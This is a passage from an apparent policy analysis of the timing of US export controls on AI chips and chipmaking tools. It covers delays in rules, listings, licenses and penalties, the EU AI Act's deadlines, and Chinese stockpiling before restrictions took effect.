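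This timetable was the result of a bargain with China, not of the time it takes to write or process a regulation. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China agreed to suspend the rare earth export controls it had announced on October 9 and to issue general licenses for exports of several minerals to US users. The Affiliates Rule was useful to the US government as a concession, whatever effect it had on Chinese buyers.

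The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. BIS filed an extension at 4:15 p.m. on November 5, which gave companies one working day before the weekend and the scheduled return of the rule the following week. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end date to January 10, 2027. (One passage of the extension misdates the original rule to September 20, 2025, which would add ten days to any interval calculated from it.)

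A suspension with an end date gives affected buyers a long lead time, in this case the 14 months from November 10, 2025, to January 10, 2027. Under the simple binding-date formula, an unlisted subsidiary that bought 1.5 times its usual amount throughout that period would first run short 21 months after the suspension began, or about seven months after the rule returned. This applies only to goods the subsidiary could buy without a license during the suspension, which excludes most advanced AI chips going to China. The subsidiary also couldn't be sure the rule would return, but that uncertainty would not necessarily prevent stockpiling. Alessandria and colleagues found that importers stocked up ahead of tariff increases they considered quite unlikely.

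### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule took effect three days after it was filed, but it changed a legal position that was nearly 18 years old. In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it could not have imported.

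Officials had wanted to change this for some time before November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays a report by Axios that the Commerce Department delayed action over the previous year, even though the Treasury pressed for it and President Trump approved it three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly worried about trade tensions with China. If the first of those approvals counts as the determination, the legal lag could have been many months, nearly all of it before the public saw a text. This account is more informative about the delay than the three days in the table, but it relies on unnamed officials during a dispute between departments, so it can't give a reliable number of days.

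The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the license requirement, with its threshold of 12 million units, for data centers that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries. The document exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the buyer is a US-based company or its subsidiary. Another provision gives chip designers in certain countries fewer ways to show that a chip made for them falls outside the controls.

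Some press reports gave the whole rule a 90-day delay. Inquisitr, for example, wrote that it "takes effect in 90 days", although further down the same article it correctly explained that existing operators had to get licenses within 90 days of the effective date. The rule text settles the matter, because it makes the rule effective on the day of publication, November 19. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) likewise reported that the restrictions bound exporters immediately. (The start of the process is slightly less tidy. BIS dated its press release November 15, a Sunday, while law firms give Monday, November 16, as the day it issued or filed the rule.)

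The 90 days come from a much narrower provision. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to obtain a license if it wants to continue. The deadline is therefore February 17, 2027. The separate 30-day savings clause covers certain shipments that were already on their way and runs until about December 19, 2026.

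Suppose a data center in Japan was renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company when the rule came out. Each chip provides about 15,800 units of processing performance, so together they provide 15.8 million, which is over the threshold. From November 19, a supplier needed a license to ship another 200 chips to the same data center for that customer. If the chips had already left, the savings clause might have allowed their delivery. The operator could keep renting out the original 1,000 until February 17. It could also get below the threshold by cutting the Chinese company back to 700 chips, provided it wasn't serving other such customers there or at linked data centers.

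The 90 days may be too short even for an operator that wants to comply, because it must have the license by the deadline, not just have applied for it. A license review can take that long even without pauses, and the CSIS survey suggests that much longer waits are common. An operator that applied on the first day could easily have no answer by February 17. Unless BIS processes these applications faster or chooses not to act against companies that are still waiting, the rule will cut off some services that BIS would have approved.

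The penalty for missing the deadline is also unusual. The data center already has its chips, so it is threatened with "future export restrictions". That is serious for an operator that plans to expand or replace its chips soon, but less so for one that has just bought all it needs. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged, which may give operators another reason to wait.

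Chinese customers can use the 90 days to train more models on rented chips before they lose access. How much more they can train depends on how many chips the data centers have free. Companies may comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, two months after it takes effect.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a much longer timetable, with separate dates for when duties begin and when they can be enforced, stages that the US rules often combine. The act regulates what developers may offer in Europe, so it is not an export control. It came into force on August 1, 2024. Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, including by fining providers, on August 2, 2026.

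For 365 days, the Commission could not fine a developer that broke these duties. During that year, all providers still had to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, and those with the most capable models also had to assess and reduce serious risks. Large companies often comply with a law before anyone can punish them, partly because they expect to deal with the same regulator later. But a company willing to take the risk could have treated August 2026 as the real start date.

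Providers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025, into line with the act. A model released on August 1, 2025, therefore got two more years than one released the next day. This gave developers a reason to release early, much as a coming export ban gives buyers a reason to order early. The incentive was probably weak, because developers replace their leading models so often that few from mid-2025 would still matter two years later.

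Later proposals to delay the act mainly concerned other provisions. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also proposed postponing the duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. Neither proposal affected the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

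The act also gave developers far more warning than any of the US rules. The April 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, but negotiators had agreed on them by December 2023, almost 20 months before they applied. This long lead time does less harm than it would before a chip ban, when buyers could stockpile chips. Developers can't get around a documentation duty that way, and the extra months give them time to prepare.

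## Listing, licensing and penalty records

Much of BIS's work is deciding which companies to list, which sales to license and whom to penalize. These decisions can take far longer than bringing a finished rule into force.

### Thirteen months without a new listing

Koren and Spicher (2026) calculate in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After October 2025 it added none for more than a year, a gap that was already the longest since 2008 by June 26, 2026.

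The gap in additions to the US trade blacklist ended on November 23, 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia. The Jerusalem Post's *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist amid Nvidia investigation*, a Reuters report, confirms that the previous additions were made in October 2025. At its earlier pace, BIS would have made 11 updates in those roughly 13 months.

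The slowdown in listings began before the trade truce with China, which is usually cited as its cause. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. Kharon, a risk research firm, notes that the September additions were the first since March, so BIS had gone more than five months without one. BIS added the year's 143 names in a few large batches. Spread evenly over the year, they would have averaged about 14 every 35 days.

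Frequent updates matter because companies on the list can change their names or buy through someone new. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy US electronics for Iranian weapons. It changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry both times. If BIS updates the list every 35 days, a new front company identified on a random day will wait an average of between two and three weeks for the next update. During a 13-month gap, the average wait is more than six months.

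The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, would have made some of these updates unnecessary. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that it extended restrictions to 20,000 companies in China alone. BIS has therefore gone most of the past year without the rule or new listings.

### Approved but unpublished

In 2025, the interagency committee that runs the US Entity List approved more than 100 companies for listing, but the Commerce Department did not publish the listings, according to a June 2026 Reuters report in Malay Mail, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips. One source said that at least 75 of the Chinese entities awaiting listing worked in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

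The committee had approved listing DeepSeek and CXMT by the end of 2025, but the November 2026 additions included neither. Their legal lag had therefore reached at least 327 days. The part of the October 2022 chip rule's lag that outsiders can date was 56 days. The 327-day estimate relies on two unnamed sources. BIS did not comment on the two companies or explain the gap, but said it used many enforcement tools every day.

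According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that US defense companies, carmakers and chipmakers need, and it had already used export controls on those minerals as leverage in trade talks.

The fear of retaliation was reasonable. In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and other large companies to its own list of firms it accuses of aiding China's military. Semafor reported that the Pentagon had posted the list in February and withdrawn it minutes later. Being on the list does not automatically trigger sanctions, so it is milder than an Entity List entry. China still responded on June 22 by banning dual-use exports to ten US entities, including two rare earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's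 *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban took effect that day and that exporters had to stop even deliveries already under way.

Delaying the listings probably matters more for CXMT than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek already needs a license for advanced AI chips because it is Chinese, so listing it would mostly restrict its purchases of other US goods and technology. CXMT, a chipmaker, depends on machines, parts and materials that the countrywide rules only partly cover. Both companies have had plenty of warning. More than a year before the June article, Reuters and others reported that Commerce was considering listing CXMT, which gave it time to stockpile.

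The delay may matter most for little-known companies because, according to one of Reuters' sources, US suppliers may not know what they do unless BIS lists them. A supplier can easily look up DeepSeek, but a small electronics trader with a new name may pass all of the supplier's checks. Several little-known companies had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones that were later recovered in Poland. Officials had also identified dozens that were selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

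### Administrative and deliberate delay

A delay is administrative if officials need the time to collect evidence, draft a text or complete a review, and deliberate if the decision is ready but someone chooses to hold it. More staff could shorten an administrative delay but would do little about a deliberate one. For the unpublished listings, the delay after the committee's vote looks almost entirely deliberate, because publication was the only step left.

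Megaspeed is a better-documented but mixed case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives a timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing signs that chips might be going to unauthorized buyers. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months later.

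The delay up to June 2025 looks mostly administrative, and lasted between 6 and 17 months depending on when in 2024 the investigation began. Most of the delay over the next 17 months probably wasn't administrative. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favored listing Megaspeed for months (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick by saying he was being careful not to upset China (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported similar stalling over the remote-access rule.

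Commerce filed the listing ten days after Bessent's complaint, which also suggests that paperwork was not the obstacle. The filing came during a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US officials suspected of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless. A senator had meanwhile proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide.

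A criminal investigation may be a more innocent reason for part of the delay. The Justice Department took over the lead in that investigation after the June 2025 inspection, and investigators sometimes avoid publicly restricting a suspect so as not to alert it. But Megaspeed already knew about the investigation because agents had visited its offices, and the New York Times reported on it that October.

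The committee's 30-day voting deadline could not prevent this kind of delay, because there is no deadline for publishing the result. It isn't clear whether the supportive departments got a formal committee vote on Megaspeed before November 2026.

The damage from the delay depends on what Megaspeed could still buy. Nvidia's refusal to sell should have closed the main supply route in June 2025, well before any government restriction. But in November 2026, Nvidia's directory still described Megaspeed as an official cloud partner, and BIS had given other sellers no public notice to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing cites only a risk of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

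Even the completed listing may be weaker than it looks, because BIS left out a footnote that it often uses to cover foreign-made goods containing US technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop sales of AI chips, most of which are made outside the United States. BIS replied that its existing chip rules cover such sales. Its position seems plausible, but a seller could cite the missing footnote to dispute it.

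### License reviews

A slow license review works against the exporter and helps a government trying to slow the buyer down, because the delay acts as a temporary ban. If BIS takes 210 days to review the application to sell 5,000 of the hypothetical Marlow chips, the Chinese buyer gets none of them for seven months, even if BIS eventually approves the sale.

The best recent evidence on waiting times is the CSIS survey from January to March 2026. Thirty-one exporters gave substantive answers. Fifty-six percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and a third reported averages of at least 300 days. Only 22 percent reported an average within the 90 days allowed by regulation. BIS's own average for fiscal year 2023 was 38 days.

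These figures come from different sets of applications, so they do not show that reviews have become five times slower. BIS's average covered applications for all kinds of goods and destinations. About two-thirds of the CSIS survey's respondents were in the semiconductor industry, where applications are often sensitive, and nearly all were large companies. CSIS also distributed the survey through three industry associations whose members want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to answer.

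BIS also averages over applications, while CSIS reports the share of companies, so the two statistics could differ widely for the same year. Suppose four companies file 900 simple applications that take 30 days each, and six others file 100 difficult ones that take 200 days each. The average application takes 47 days, but 60 percent of the companies wait more than 180 days on average.

Changes reported by the same companies are better evidence of a slowdown. In the survey, 78 percent said reviews had lengthened over the previous 12 months, and 67 percent said the increase was significant. Miller & Chevalier also describe slower processing, and mention high staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes. It is fairly safe to conclude that reviews for large chip companies slowed, but it is unclear by how much, or whether reviews also slowed for exporters in general.

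Some of this delay also seems deliberate. Several respondents said that applications for China appeared to stop at the final stage while reviewers waited for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. Companies that named China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others. But one group had only 20 companies and the other only 7, and applications for China may be harder to judge. Other complaints sound more like ordinary administrative problems, such as long waits for BIS to assign an officer and a shortage of staff who understand semiconductors.

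BIS thus seems to have held back both Chinese listings and licenses for China. Withholding listings let trade continue, but withholding licenses stopped it, so a study that measured only the missing listings would find that controls on China had loosened and overlook the tightening for chip exporters with pending applications. In January 2026, BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but the change does little for companies if BIS never decides their applications.

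Slow reviews also hold up harmless sales along with dangerous ones. Among companies that disclosed a figure, 76 percent had more than $10 million in exports waiting, and 54 percent of respondents said they had lost business. Most respondents also had foreign competitors with comparable products, and those familiar with allied governments' licensing said most reviews there took 60 days or less. If the customer buys an equivalent product elsewhere, the US exporter loses the sale and China gets the capability anyway. Such substitution is less likely for the best AI chips than for products with many suppliers.

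### Penalty cases

Penalties come much later. The table covers five settlements over chips, chipmaking equipment, design tools and related electronics. The violation dates come from the government's allegations or the companies' admissions. The table uses only years for Applied Materials, so the intervals for that case are ranges.

| Company | What it supplied | First violation | Last violation | Settlement | First violation to settlement | Last violation to settlement |
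|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Hard drives to Huawei | Aug. 2020 | Sept. 2021 | Apr. 2023, $300 million | 32 months | 19 months |
| GlobalFoundries | Chip wafers to SJ Semiconductor | Feb. 2021 | Oct. 2022 | Nov. 2024, $0.5 million | 45 months | 25 months |
| Cadence | Chip design tools to a Chinese military university | Feb. 2015 | Apr. 2021 | July 2025, $140 million | 125 months | 51 months |
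| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese chipmaker | 2021 | 2022 | Feb. 2026, $252 million | 50 to 61 months | 38 to 49 months |
| Bosch | Sensors and automotive software to Huawei | Sept. 2020 | Sept. 2024 | June 2026, $36 million | 69 months | 21 months |

The median time from the first violation to the settlement is between four and five years, and the median from the last violation is 25 months. The second figure is closer to the time the government needs to finish a case, because the first also includes the period when nobody stopped the shipments.

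The enforcement lag for Bosch, the German engineering company, depends on whether it is measured to the penalty or to the end of the violations. Bosch's shipments to Huawei continued for 48 months, and the settlement came 21 months after they ended. If the shipments were spread evenly over that period, the average one went unpunished for 45 months. But the penalty did not stop the shipments. Bosch disclosed the violations itself, so its own review probably ended them. If the lag is measured to the end of the shipments instead, the average falls to 24 months.

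The rule in the Bosch case took legal effect in 2020 but apparently did not work in practice for the products involved until four years later. BIS introduced it to cover some foreign-made goods produced with US technology. Miller & Chevalier explain that two of Bosch's German subsidiaries used US-derived chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers in their plants, so they needed US licenses for products made in Germany. BIS found that Bosch's small US compliance team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the new rule.

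Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, also misread the rules. After BIS listed one of its customers, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff concluded that the finished machines were no longer American, using a test from customs law that does not appear in the export regulations. BIS imposed the maximum penalty of twice the value of the sales, which implies that the equipment was worth about $126 million. The customer could presumably keep using the machines throughout the investigation.

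Cadence, which makes chip-design software, had clearer warning signs. It sold to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was already on the Entity List. According to Miller & Chevalier, Cadence's lawyers identified the link and worked to end the relationship, but sales to an associated entity continued afterward. The company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and admitted 61 violations of the export regulations.

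Recent criminal cases over AI chips have moved faster. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty over Nvidia chips they had exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025, 12 months after the first violation and 5 months after the last. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over Nvidia chips, some of which had reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over sales in 2024 and 2025. The delays in the last two cases are counted only up to the charges, and a conviction can take much longer.

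Late penalties deter less. Suppose the Marlow's maker would earn $50 million from an illegal sale worth $100 million, and would face the maximum administrative fine of $200 million if BIS found out. If the fine came immediately, a company that cared only about money would avoid the sale if the chance of getting caught were above 25 percent. If the fine came five years later and the company discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, the fine would be equivalent to about $124 million today, and the threshold would rise to about 40 percent. Prison sentences and lost export privileges add to the deterrent, but many fines are well below the maximum. GlobalFoundries, which disclosed its own violations, paid about 3 percent of the $17 million its shipments were worth.

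### Violations that never become cases

Completed cases can show how long the government took to handle the violations it found, but not how many it missed. Koren and Spicher counted seven BIS enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June. Seven cases would imply 14 violators if BIS catches half of them, or 700 if it catches 1 percent. The records would look the same either way, so estimating the total requires other evidence, such as trade data or chips found in Chinese data centers.

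The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Large companies with compliance departments sometimes report themselves, as Bosch did. A shell company set up to smuggle chips has no reason to do so, and if it avoids detection, it may never appear in any record.

Recent cases look faster partly because the slow ones have not finished. A violation from October 2024 can appear in a record compiled in December 2026 only if the authorities acted within 26 months. No case under the October 2022 chip rule could yet have taken ten years, as Cadence's did. The smuggling prosecutions therefore do not show that enforcement has become much quicker.

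Fewer listings could also mean fewer enforcement cases later. Six of the seven enforcement actions in 2026 came from violations of the Entity List. If BIS does not list a company, many ordinary sales to it remain legal. A drop in such cases a few years from now might reflect the listings BIS did not make in 2026 more than better compliance by exporters.

Government totals need similar care. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, but they gave no dates, so a lag can't be calculated. They also reported an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration. Seagate alone paid $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that penalty would be $5.4 billion, far more than the $428 million in the table's three later settlements. The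 departments may have used a different comparison, but they did not explain how they made it.

### Staff and budgets

BIS has been small for its workload. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. That staff and budget covered all US dual-use exports, including goods that might reach Russia or Iran. Congress added $44 million for fiscal year 2026, and BIS began hiring more agents and overseas officers.

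BIS has requested another $215 million for fiscal year 2027. The request would raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and, according to Miller & Chevalier, more than double the enforcement team. The team would also gain specialized engineers, who could help investigators recognize controlled technology. The current enforcement budget is less than half of what Applied Materials paid in its settlement.

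More agents should help most with finding violations and finishing cases. They could inspect more buyers abroad and follow up on suspicious shipments while they can still be traced. But BIS has to recruit and train them first, and the table suggests that a case can easily take two years after the violations end. If the money arrives in 2027, many of the resulting settlements may not appear until 2029 or later. The average lag could rise at first, as a larger team works through older violations.

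The effect on licenses would probably be smaller, because most of the increase is for enforcement. CSIS recommends hiring more licensing officers with technical expertise and giving career staff more authority over routine cases. Those changes could shorten the wait for an officer, but they wouldn't shorten a hold that BIS's leaders have imposed on applications for China. The listings of DeepSeek and CXMT don't depend on the budget either, since Commerce could publish them with its current staff.

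## Trade and company records of stockpiling

Chinese companies stocked up on chips before the United States cut off the electronics company Huawei in 2020, on chipmaking equipment before US allies restricted it in 2023, and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US rule of December 2024. The surge multiplier s, the ratio of purchases to their normal rate, was probably between 1.2 and 1.6 for Huawei's main supply of chips and between 2 and 4 for HBM. It is much less certain for the equipment.

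The Huawei estimate comes from company accounts and an inference about one customer's identity. The memory and equipment figures are mostly analysts' estimates. None of the three comes from customs records.

### The baseline problem

A buyer's normal rate of purchases is hard to estimate when its needs are growing. Suppose a cloud company usually orders 1,000 of the hypothetical Marlow chip a month, but orders 2,000 a month in the four months before a ban. If its needs haven't changed, it has stockpiled four months of extra supply. But if growing demand for AI would have led it to buy 1,600 a month anyway, s, the ratio of actual to normal purchases, is only 1.25, and the extra supply lasts one month. Subsidies also make the normal rate hard to estimate, because they can raise purchases even when nobody expects a restriction.

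Even the seller may not know whether a customer is stockpiling or buying to meet ordinary demand. Before the 2020 cutoff, Huawei ordered so many of one chip that executives at TSMC, the chip's Taiwanese manufacturer, wondered whether they had underestimated global demand, according to *Huawei out-hustles Trump by stockpiling chips needed for China 5G* (2020), a Bloomberg story published by The Nation Thailand.

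The simplest way to estimate a baseline is to use the buyer's own earlier purchases, although these may already include some stockpiling. Another is to use the growth in sales to customers that the restriction doesn't affect. Inventories help too, since chips that go straight into products add nothing to a stockpile. Customs data cover a whole country but usually don't identify the final buyer. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, examined whether Huawei's stockpiling had been large enough to reduce China's entire trade surplus in 2018. Reports at the time put that stockpile at three months' to a year's worth of chips.

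### Huawei before the 2020 chip rule

BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still manufacture chips designed by Huawei's HiSilicon unit. On May 15, 2020, BIS restricted this with a rule on foreign-made chips produced with US technology. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”* states that chips already in production by that date could still ship until September 14. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on September 15, according to its *2020 Annual Report*.

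Huawei had much more than those four months of warning. Reuters reported possible changes to the rule in November 2019, according to CDRinfo's *New U.S. Regulations Could Cut Huawei Off From Chip Suppliers, Including TSMC* (2020). Alper and Freifeld (2020) reported in *U.S. mulls cutting Huawei off from global chip suppliers* that officials had a draft by February 2020. The lead time from the first report to the last shipment was about ten months.

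The best evidence on the surge comes from TSMC's accounts, which show that an unnamed "Customer B" bought NT$152.9 billion of products in 2019 and NT$167.4 billion in 2020. This is very likely Huawei, which PhoneArena's *Huawei is reportedly all out of its homegrown chips* describes as once TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple. Huawei could buy for only about eight and a half months of 2020, so its average monthly purchases rose from NT$12.7 billion to NT$19.7 billion, a factor s of about 1.55.

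Some of that increase was probably ordinary growth. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Nine Months Ended September 30, 2020* (2020) implies that sales to customers based outside China rose 25 percent from the same months of 2019. If Huawei's needs had grown equally fast, s would be only 1.24. But the 2019 baseline is probably too high because Huawei was already stockpiling that year.

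Huawei's purchases from TSMC accelerated toward the end of the grace period. Customers based in China bought NT$79.0 billion from TSMC in the third quarter of 2020. In the fourth quarter, without Huawei, China's share of TSMC's revenue fell to 6 percent (S&P Global), or roughly NT$22 billion of NT$361.5 billion (TSMC, 2021). If the other Chinese customers bought the same amount in both quarters, Huawei was buying at about 1.8 times its 2019 rate in the final weeks. Part of the increase may have come from a $700 million order, worth about a month and a half of purchases at the 2019 rate. Asia Economy's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* cites Taiwanese media reports that Huawei placed the order just before the May announcement.

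The simple binding-date formula can be applied to these figures if L is measured from January 2020, when the annual accounts begin. L is then 8.5 months, and an s of 1.24 to 1.55 puts the first shortage between mid-November 2020 and early February 2021. Any chips left over from 2019 would delay the shortage.

Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020) put Huawei's store of chips and other components at 167.4 billion yuan at the end of 2019, up 73.4 percent in a year when revenue grew 19.1 percent. But Huawei's annual report shows that this total also included finished goods, work in progress and some contract costs. Raw materials, which would include unused chips, made up only 58.5 billion yuan. They rose to 89.2 billion yuan by the end of 2020 while total inventories hardly changed, so a study that looked only at the total would miss the increase.

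At the 2020 rate of sales, the raw materials would have covered about 2.3 months of the cost of goods sold, up from 1.5 months a year earlier. The 2020 figure was measured after three and a half months without deliveries from TSMC. It is a rough company-wide average, so the company could have had many months' supply of one chip and a shortage of another.

Huawei's chip supply varied widely by product. In September 2020, an expert quoted in the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, estimated that Huawei had about 10 million Kirin 9000 phone chips, enough for half a year of shipments. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, noted that this assumed Huawei had all the other parts for the phones. For 5G base stations, which connect phones to the network, TSMC had increased production of the main chip in late 2019 and delivered more than 2 million before the cutoff. Huawei told Chinese phone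 carriers that it had enough parts for 2021 and beyond.

(One higher figure seems to be a mistranslation. Cha, in *Announcement of Huawei 2020 Annual Report*, first has Huawei's chairman saying the company had stockpiled enough chips for two years. In the fuller quotation that follows, the two years refer to how long the US sanctions had lasted.)

Huawei showed signs of a phone shortage even before the cutoff. In August 2020, Richard Yu, who ran its consumer business, said its phones had "no chip supply" (Fortune, 2020). TSMC had been unable to accept new orders from Huawei since May, and on August 17 BIS extended the rule, which made it harder for Huawei to buy substitutes from other chip designers. Barrett (2021) reported in *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off* that Huawei's revenue then fell 11 percent in the fourth quarter. In March 2021, a Counterpoint analyst expected Huawei's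 chips to run out that quarter or the next.

This is close to what the formula predicts for phones, although chips weren't Huawei's only problem. Its phones had lost Google's apps in 2019, which hurt sales abroad, and a worldwide chip shortage was developing. The formula works badly for base stations, where the stockpile appears to have lasted at least a year longer. Huawei still had to use some less advanced parts that consumed more power, and it promised to pay part of the carriers' extra electricity costs. The control may have reduced the quality of base stations well before it reduced their number.

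Huawei also seems to have rationed its chips. HiSilicon's share of the world market for phone processors fell from 16 percent in the second quarter of 2020 to 3 percent a year later and 0.4 percent a year after that, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*. It reached zero in the third quarter of 2022. The last chips lasted two years, but Huawei was short of them for most of that time. A control can therefore start to limit a company long before its stockpile runs out.

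Stockpiling was also expensive. Barrett reports that buying chips helped cut Huawei's cash flow by 61.5 percent in 2020, to $5.4 billion. Huawei wrote down 11.3 billion yuan of inventory that year, three times as much as in 2019, partly because the US rules might prevent it from using some of the materials. A company with plenty of one component may still be unable to finish a product because it can't buy another.

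### Chipmaking equipment before the allied controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. According to CSIS, the Netherlands agreed in March 2023 to restrict exports of its more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Japan's controls took effect on July 23, 2023, and the Dutch controls on September 1. Chinese chipmakers therefore had nine to eleven months to buy equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers that US suppliers could no longer sell them.

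Similar gaps followed later US rules. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching controls six months late or never, and that Chinese companies place rush orders for years' worth of equipment during these gaps. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* also concludes that Chinese chipmakers built a huge stockpile between October 2022 and December 2024.

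These descriptions are hard to turn into a value of s. Patel and colleagues say that many important suppliers now get well over 40 percent of their revenue from China. If a supplier's Chinese share rose from 25 to 40 percent while its other sales stayed the same, its Chinese sales doubled. If the share started at 12 percent, its Chinese sales grew almost fivefold. Orders for two extra years of equipment during a six-month gap would require an s of 5, assuming suppliers could deliver it all in that time. The true value of s could be much lower if "years' worth" refers to orders for only a few types of machine.

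Ordinary expansion explains some of the buying. The memory maker CXMT increased its capacity from 70,000 silicon wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a trade press report cited by CSIS. A chipmaker growing that fast needs many new machines whether or not a ban is coming, and Chinese subsidies helped pay for them. But China was subsidizing its chipmakers partly because it expected more controls, so some of this growth may not belong in the baseline.

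The timing of purchases is better evidence of stockpiling. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after US commentators identified HBM as a likely target. Patel and colleagues say it bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to join the Entity List. They also report that Japanese suppliers earned higher margins by charging extra for fast delivery. A company facing a deadline has more reason to pay those charges than one expanding routinely.

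Months of supply is a misleading measure for machines that last for years. A phone maker that runs out of imported chips may have to stop production entirely, but a chipmaker that can't buy new machines can keep using the ones it has. Suppose a chipmaker has 50 machines and plans to add 10 a year, but buys 20 in the year before a complete ban. It starts the ban with 70 machines instead of the planned 60, and falls behind its plan after a year. Three years into the ban, if no machines have broken down, it still has 70 instead of the planned 90, so its capacity is only 22 percent below plan.

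This makes the formula hard to test against China's experience. With an L of 11 months and an s of 2, equipment shortages would have begun around August 2024. In December 2024, CSIS reported that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was making only tens of thousands of wafers of advanced 7-nanometer chips a month, though it had hoped to make hundreds of thousands. Yet Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. The controls were holding production back, but these figures don't show a date when the stockpile ran out.

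Legal purchases may have mattered more than the stockpile. Patel and colleagues note that China could still buy an older type of DUV machine capable of making 7-nanometer chips. Many other tools work for both old and advanced chips, so a factory could claim to need them for the older kind. In the formula, this raises w, the supply that continues through workarounds. By contrast, SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind, because the control came before the first delivery and left it with nothing to stockpile. CSIS expected the lack of these machines to limit SMIC's advanced production for many years.

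### High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

Buyers had five months between the first press report of the HBM rule, on July 31, 2024, and the final compliance deadline on December 31. Reuters reported on August 6 that Huawei, Baidu and smaller Chinese companies were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM. According to Asia Economy's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*, one of Reuters' sources said the buying had started early that year. The buyers mostly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations behind the most advanced version (Asia Times).

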